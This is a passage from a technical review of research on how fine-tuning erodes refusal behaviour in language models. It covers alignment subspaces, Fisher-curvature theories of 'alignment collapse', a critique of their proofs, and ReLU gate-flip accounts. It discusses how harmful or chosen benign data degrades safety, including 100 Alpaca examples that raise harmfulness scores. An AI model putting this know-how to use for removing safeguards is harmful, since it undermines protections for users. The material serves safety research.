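In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested directions instead of individual weights in five Llama and Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they took the change from the base model to the aligned model and found the directions that account for most of it. They did the same for a version trained only on safe answers. Then they fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along these directions.

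Weight changes from harmful training lined up with the alignment directions no more than changes from mathematical training did, which suggests that the directions are not specific to safety. Neither kind of change lined up with them more than with random directions. Changes along the alignment directions tended to affect behaviour more than changes along random ones, but they improved mathematics as well as increasing harmfulness. The extra effect was sometimes slight. With three quarters of the directions kept in Llama 3.2 1B, the average harmfulness score (from 1 to 5) was 3.66 for alignment directions and 3.56 for random ones.

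They also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, while mathematical ability fell faster. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, so filtering out the harmful part of a weight change also removes useful learning.

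They draw a similar conclusion about internal vectors, where harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions. This can be consistent with linear probes separating the two kinds of prompt. If harmful prompts cluster around +1 on a line and helpful ones around −1, a probe can easily tell them apart even though both groups lie on the same line.

### Where these findings conflict

Wei and colleagues found weights that matter for refusal and much less for other abilities, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions with that property. The two results can both hold because Wei and colleagues removed parts of a finished model, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues removed parts of a later weight change. A model can have weights that matter mainly for refusal even if every later change that damages refusal also affects other abilities. The freezing experiment supports this explanation, since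 protecting the critical weights mostly failed to protect refusal.

The conflict with AsFT is harder to resolve. Yang and colleagues kept weight changes close to the alignment direction and preserved both refusal and accuracy, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues kept changes along alignment directions and found no selective benefit. Timing may explain part of the conflict, because a penalty during training lets the model learn the task another way, while a filter applied afterwards only deletes some of what it learned. The two groups also used different tasks and mixtures of harmful data. Running both methods on the same models and data would show whether timing is the reason.

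Ponkshe and colleagues tested subspaces built from the weight changes of earlier training, but they describe their results as evidence against any linear safety subspace. Refusal could be most sensitive in quite different directions, and the next theory starts from those.

### How curvature can bend training towards sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain how training on an unrelated task can reach the sensitive directions at all. They measure refusal by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, and call the fall in this number the loss of utility. If the starting weights θ* are optimal, a small weight change Δ costs approximately

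½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the *Fisher information matrix*. It records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to weight changes in each direction. There is no term proportional to Δ because no small change can improve on an optimum. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the loss.

If F is large in only a few directions, a random change will mostly miss them. That fits the robustness to random changes inside the basin. An unrelated task might seem just as safe, but its training path can curve. The theory requires three conditions:

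- Refusal is sensitive mainly in a few directions.
- The first step of fine-tuning is almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later steps towards them.

To see how this works, let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its matrix of second derivatives. Idealised training moves the weights continuously at a velocity of −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes too, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg. After a short time t, the weights have therefore moved by

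Δ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

Let P pick out the part along the sensitive directions. If the first step is exactly perpendicular to them, Pg is zero and only the second term remains:

PΔ ≈ ½ t² P H g

The drift towards the sensitive directions grows with the square of time, and the loss grows with the square of the drift. If γ is the size of PHg, weighted by the sensitivity in F, the loss is about

½ (½ γ t²)² = γ² t⁴ / 8

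Doubling the training time multiplies this by 16, and tripling it by 81.

The same thing happens in a model with two weights. Let a be a weight for the new task and s a weight for refusal, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a − 2as, and the loss of refusal is 5s². At the start, training increases a at a rate of 1 and doesn't change s. But s grows at a rate of 2a, so it starts to move once a has grown. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about t². At t = 0.1 the loss of refusal is about 0.0005, and at t = 0.2 it is about 0.008, 16 times as much.

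### Testing the assumptions

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their conclusion that damage is structurally inevitable under their three conditions. The quadratic formula for the loss has an error proportional to the cube of the weight change, and the weight change grows in proportion to t, so the proven lower limit is a t⁴ term minus an error of order t³. When t is small, the error can be larger than the t⁴ term, because t³ is much larger than t⁴ (a hundred times as large at t = 0.01).

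A small change to the example shows that this matters. Let the loss of refusal be 5(s − a²)² instead of 5s². The curvature at the start is the same, so all three conditions still hold. But a weight change is now harmless whenever s equals a², and training happens to follow that curve closely. At t = 0.2 the loss is about 0.00001, some 600 times smaller than before, and it grows with the eighth power of time. The fourth-power law therefore also requires that the harmless directions don't curve along with the training path. The two would rarely match this closely, so fourth-power growth may still be common.

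Real models don't start at an optimum either. Without a system prompt, some of the randomly altered Vicuna models refused more often than the original. If refusal can still improve, fine-tuning can raise or lower it in proportion to t from the first step. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it sets a lower limit on the loss for small changes in every direction, which again rules out any direction that improves refusal in proportion to the change.

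Any small overlap between the first step and the sensitive directions also produces drift proportional to t, which dominates at first. The fourth-power law could then apply only in a middle period, after the drift from curvature exceeds this initial drift and before the approximations fail. Cao and colleagues measured a large loss of harmfulness separation after 25 of 200 steps, so any slow start would have to end by then.

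The theory also needs the model's probabilities to vary smoothly with the weights, to third order. Models with SwiGLU blocks and softmax attention meet this requirement, but a ReLU network meets it only between gate flips.

### What the curvature experiments measured

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tested two parts of the theory, but not the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues say that measuring the curvature term currently takes too much compute.

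They first estimated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few directions dominated, as the theory requires. But if each answer contributes one gradient, as in the paper's formula, at most 100 directions can have nonzero sensitivity in the estimate. Most of the 4,096 directions would therefore look insensitive for any model, and only the decline in sensitivity within the first 100 is informative.

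They then calculated an *overlap score* for models fine-tuned on seven datasets. It applies the quadratic formula to the actual weight change, so a high score means training moved the weights far along sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the score was generally higher for datasets that made the models more harmful. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had picked because they damage safety. It raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a 1-to-5 scale, but its overlap score didn't clearly stand out from those of harmless datasets.

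With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA shifts the model's dominant directions, or that curvature matters more under LoRA than their score can capture. Both are possible, but there is no evidence here for either. Most of the experiments on lost refusals use LoRA.

The harmfulness results also weaken the claim of inevitability. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 originally and 1.10 after LoRA training on 100 mathematical word problems or on dialogue summaries. Training on the same word problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63. Sensitive directions could explain this difference between the models, but the LoRA experiments don't show that they do.

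The overlap score is computed from the finished weight change, so it can flag a dangerous model before anyone tests its answers, but only after training. Because it measures only where training ended, a high score could have resulted from either a straight or a curved path into the sensitive directions.

### Curvature with and without gate flips

Training paths can curve even when no gate flips. With the gates fixed, each route through a ReLU network multiplies one weight from every layer, so the output of a network with L hidden layers is a polynomial of degree L + 1 in the weights. For example, if a single unit stays on and has input 1, incoming weight w₁ and output weight w₂, the output is w₁w₂. If both weights fall from 1 to 0.9, the output falls to 0.81, whereas a linear prediction gives 0.80. The difference comes from the interaction between the two layers, just as the product 2as bends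 the path in the two-weight example. The training loss also adds curvature.

The theory of Springer and colleagues therefore doesn't depend on the partition account, and could describe a model that loses its refusals entirely within fixed regions.

Unlike smooth curvature, flips can change the gradient abruptly. While a ReLU unit is off for a training example, that example contributes no gradient to the unit's incoming weights. When the unit switches on, the contribution jumps to its full size. If this happens at time t₀ and the new gradient contribution points along a sensitive direction, the drift grows in proportion to t − t₀ and the loss in proportion to (t − t₀)². A single decisive flip would therefore be recognisable from damage that is absent until t₀ and then grows quadratically.

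Many flips would be much harder to recognise. If units switch on at a steady rate and each adds the same pull, their combined contribution to the drift grows as t². The loss then grows as t⁴, as it does with smooth curvature, so even a clean measurement of fourth-power growth wouldn't rule out a role for gates.

These flips also happen on the training examples, whereas the partition account concerns flips on harmful requests. A gate flip on a mathematics problem can redirect training without any gate flipping on a request for help robbing a bank. Smooth training can also shift a harmful request's vectors across boundaries that no training example crosses.

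The two explanations overlap in much of what they predict:

| Observation | Sensitive directions and curvature | Partition account |
|---|---|---|
| Trained changes do more damage than random ones of the same length | Predicted | Possible if only a few gates matter |
| Refusal rates drop suddenly | Possible with yes-or-no scoring | Possible with yes-or-no scoring |
| Training only the attention weights weakens refusal | Possible | Possible if vectors cross fixed boundaries |
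| Early damage grows with t⁴ | Predicted under extra conditions | Possible if many gates flip in turn |
| Restoring the original gates restores refusal | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Refusal is lost equally with all gates held fixed | Possible | Ruled out |

Only the last two rows clearly separate the explanations, and both describe experiments that have yet to be done. The frozen-gate test covers the first. For the second, a researcher would fine-tune two copies of a ReLU-based language model on the same harmless data, one normally and one with its gates fixed to the original model's states on every training example and every harmful request. If both copies lost refusal at the same rate, gate flips would not be needed to steer the training or to produce the harmful answers. If only the normal copy lost it, releasing the gates separately on the training examples and on the harmful requests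 would help show which flips caused the loss.
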